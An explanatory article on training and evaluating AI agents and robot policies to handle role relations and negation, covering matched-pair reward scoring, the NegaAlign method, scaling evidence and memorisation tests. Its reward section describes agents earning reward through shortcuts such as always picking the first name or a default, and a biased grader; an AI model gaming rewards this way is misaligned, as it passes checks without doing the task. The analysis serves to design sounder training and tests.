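When an instruction has only one meaning, the agent has to earn less reward for ignoring the wording than for following it. Training on ordinary requests doesn't do this well, because an agent that always picks the usual person gets nearly all of them right.

Matched pairs change this, especially if the agent gets 1 when both requests in a pair are right and 0 otherwise, as in the stricter way of scoring tests. Consider an agent that ignores the roles. It must treat both requests alike, so it picks Omar with some probability q each time. Omar is right for one request and Dana for the other:

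average reward, paid per request = ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

average reward, paid per pair = q(1 − q) ≤ ¼

When training rewards each request separately, an agent that ignores the roles gets the same average reward however it chooses, so it has no reason to give up its default. When training rewards the agent only for getting both requests in a pair right, a fixed default (q = 0 or q = 1) gets no reward. The best the agent can do without reading the roles is to choose at random with equal probability, which gets a quarter of a perfect reader's reward on average.

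This reward has the same weakness as the swapped captions, because an agent can earn it with another shortcut, such as always picking the first person named. Each request therefore also needs a rewording that names the other person first, which makes a set of four. The table shows what four agents earn on average. The careful agent reads the roles but makes random errors on a tenth of requests.

| Agent | Paid per request, two requests | Paid only if both are right | Paid only if all four are right |
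|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks Omar | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Picks the first person named | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reads carefully | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

If training used only the swapped pair, an agent that picks the first name would get more reward than one that reads carefully, so it would favour the shortcut. An agent has to read carefully to get a high reward when training includes all four requests.

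A strict reward can also leave an agent with nothing to learn from. Saparina and Lapata's training method makes 16 attempts at each question and skips the question if they all score the same. Suppose an agent picks Omar by default, and picks Dana in only 1% of the cases where Dana is correct. It gets a whole pair right 1% of the time, so about 15% of pairs produce at least one success in 16 attempts. For sets of four, the figure is about 0.16%. It would make sense to start with pairs, or even with the unusual requests alone, and move on to sets of four once the agent sometimes succeeds.

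The grader also has to check the actual names in the call, because rewarding the agent by the pair makes a bias towards normal-looking results worse. For example, a grader might accept every correct result for the usual request, but accept 90% of wrong results and only 60% of correct ones for the unusual request. An agent that always picks Omar then gets an average reward of 0.9 per pair, while one that reads every request correctly gets 0.6.

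### Adding negation to a robot

The third option is to leave the trained model unchanged and add a part that handles the difficult construction. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots. With ordinary training, the policy π0.5 carried out 92.77% of positive instructions in simulation but only 2.60% of negated ones, such as an instruction to place any food except the chips on a plate.

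Their method, NegaAlign, needs no new demonstrations of robots obeying negated instructions. For each negated instruction, the researchers write at least one positive instruction that would satisfy it ("place the fries on the plate") and one that would violate it ("place the chips on the plate"). The robot already knows how to do both, so it only has to learn which one the negated instruction calls for.

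The first component is a set of small *Negation Transformation Layers*, inserted among the layers that process the instruction and the camera images. Each one summarises the instruction in two parts, one for its content and one for whether it is negated. From the content, it works out a correction that moves the instruction's activations towards those of the permitted instruction. From the other part, it computes a gate g between 0 and 1:

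new activations = old activations + g × correction

For a positive instruction, the gate should stay near 0, so the robot behaves as before.

The second component, *Teacher-Guided Visual Alignment*, addresses how the instruction affects the robot's movements. When Li and colleagues stopped the part that generates movements from using the text directly in the deeper layers, its choices hardly changed, but when they stopped the image from taking in information from the text, the policy could no longer tell permitted and forbidden instructions apart. The words therefore affect the movements mainly by changing how the model represents the picture. In training, an unmodified copy of the policy, the "teacher", is given a scene once with the permitted instruction and once with the forbidden one. The parts of the picture whose representation differs most between the two are usually the objects in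 question. Training then adjusts the new layers until the negated instruction gives those parts the same representation as the permitted one.

Both components were necessary. Without the visual alignment, success on negated instructions was 21.35%. With an ungated replacement for the new layers, it was 86.65%, but success on positive instructions fell to 40.52% because the correction applied to them too.

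In simulation, the full method raised π0.5's success on negated instructions to 88.45%, with 92.51% on positive ones. It trained 11.6 million of the model's 3.7 billion parameters in under five hours. Retraining a much larger part of the model with demonstrations of negated tasks took about 180 hours and reached about the same rate on negated instructions, 88.60%. Two other policies improved less, GR00T from 1.05% to 57.75% and π0 from 15.40% to 63.30%.

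A real robot arm's success rate on negated instructions rose from 12.4% to 88.8% across five household tasks. Told to put everything in a cabinet except a diamond, the robot succeeded in all 50 attempts, up from one. It did worst when told to hand over a piece of tableware but not the knife, succeeding in 37 of 50 attempts. It still handed over the knife on request in 21 of 25 attempts, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid knives.

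These are large gains, but the tests used the same negated sentences as the training, 13 in simulation and five on the real robot. That is fair for Li and colleagues' goal of adapting a policy to a given list of instructions, but it can't show whether the robot understands "except". A policy could pass by treating each sentence as a fixed label, so that "Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks" just means "Put the shirt in the basket".

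That also makes one of their comparisons less impressive than it looks. They had a separate small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rewrite negated instructions as positive ones, and π0.5's success rate was then only 55.70%. The rewriter made mistakes, such as turning "any food except the chips" into "any food", but unlike NegaAlign, it had not been trained on these sentences.

### Does scale fix it?

Special training may be unnecessary if larger models learn to read these sentences anyway. There is some evidence of this for roles, since the strongest commercial models of late 2025 mostly understood sentences in which two people share an object, while many open models did not. But some of the open models that failed are also very large, and companies don't publish enough about their training to show whether size made the difference.

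Making image models larger hasn't reliably helped. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* notes that larger and better versions of CLIP also confuse a caption with its negation. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, PixArt's text encoder was nearly six times as large as SDXL's two encoders combined, yet both generators scored 0.03 for how much meaning affected their pictures. Those generators are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much better at following prompts in general.

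More reasoning doesn't replace training on several readings either. When asked to list the readings of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4 found all of them for 8.4% of questions at low reasoning effort and 16.0% at high effort. The trained model, with 4 billion parameters, did so for 74.1%. GPT-5.4 found the correct query for 78% to 84% of the unambiguous questions, so its main weakness was in noticing a second meaning.

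Scale seems to be reducing some misreadings faster than others. Simple role reversals in text are probably becoming rare in the best models, but there is much weaker evidence that errors with negation and scope are too. A developer would have to check each kind of error separately before retiring a test because the newest model passes it.

### Has it learned the relation or the test?

A matched pair exposes a fixed default only if the pair wasn't in the training. NegaAlign's simulated tasks included some, such as "any food except the chips" and "any food except the fries", but a policy that had memorised both sentences would pass. To find out what such a policy has learned, a tester has to change one thing at a time. Suppose its training included only the sentence about the socks, and that the clothes are a shirt and a pair of socks:

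| What changes | Instruction | Correct result | Likely result if it only learned the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks. | Shirt in the basket | Shirt in the basket |
| The excluded item | Put the clothes in the basket, but not the shirt. | Socks in the basket | Shirt in the basket |
| The wording | Put the clothes in the basket and leave the socks out. | Shirt in the basket | Hard to predict |
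| The verb | Hand me the clothes, but not the socks. | Robot hands over the shirt | Hard to predict |
| The exclusion | Put the clothes in the basket, and don't forget the socks. | Both in the basket | Shirt in the basket |

The second row matters most, because it uses nearly the same words and requires the opposite action. A policy that reacts to any negative word would fail the last row. With NegaAlign, a researcher could also look at the gate, which should open for "leave the socks out", even though that phrase has no "not", and stay nearly closed for "don't forget the socks".

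The tester has to confirm that the robot can do each action when asked directly, as Li and colleagues did for their own tasks. Otherwise, a robot that can't hand over a shirt would look like one that misunderstood "but not". The tester also has to sort failures by type, as in the mouse and cat experiment. If a trained system mostly fails on new pairs by not acting at all, it may lack the skill. If it acts confidently but reverses the roles about half the time, it has learned the action without the relation, and more examples of the same pair are unlikely to help.
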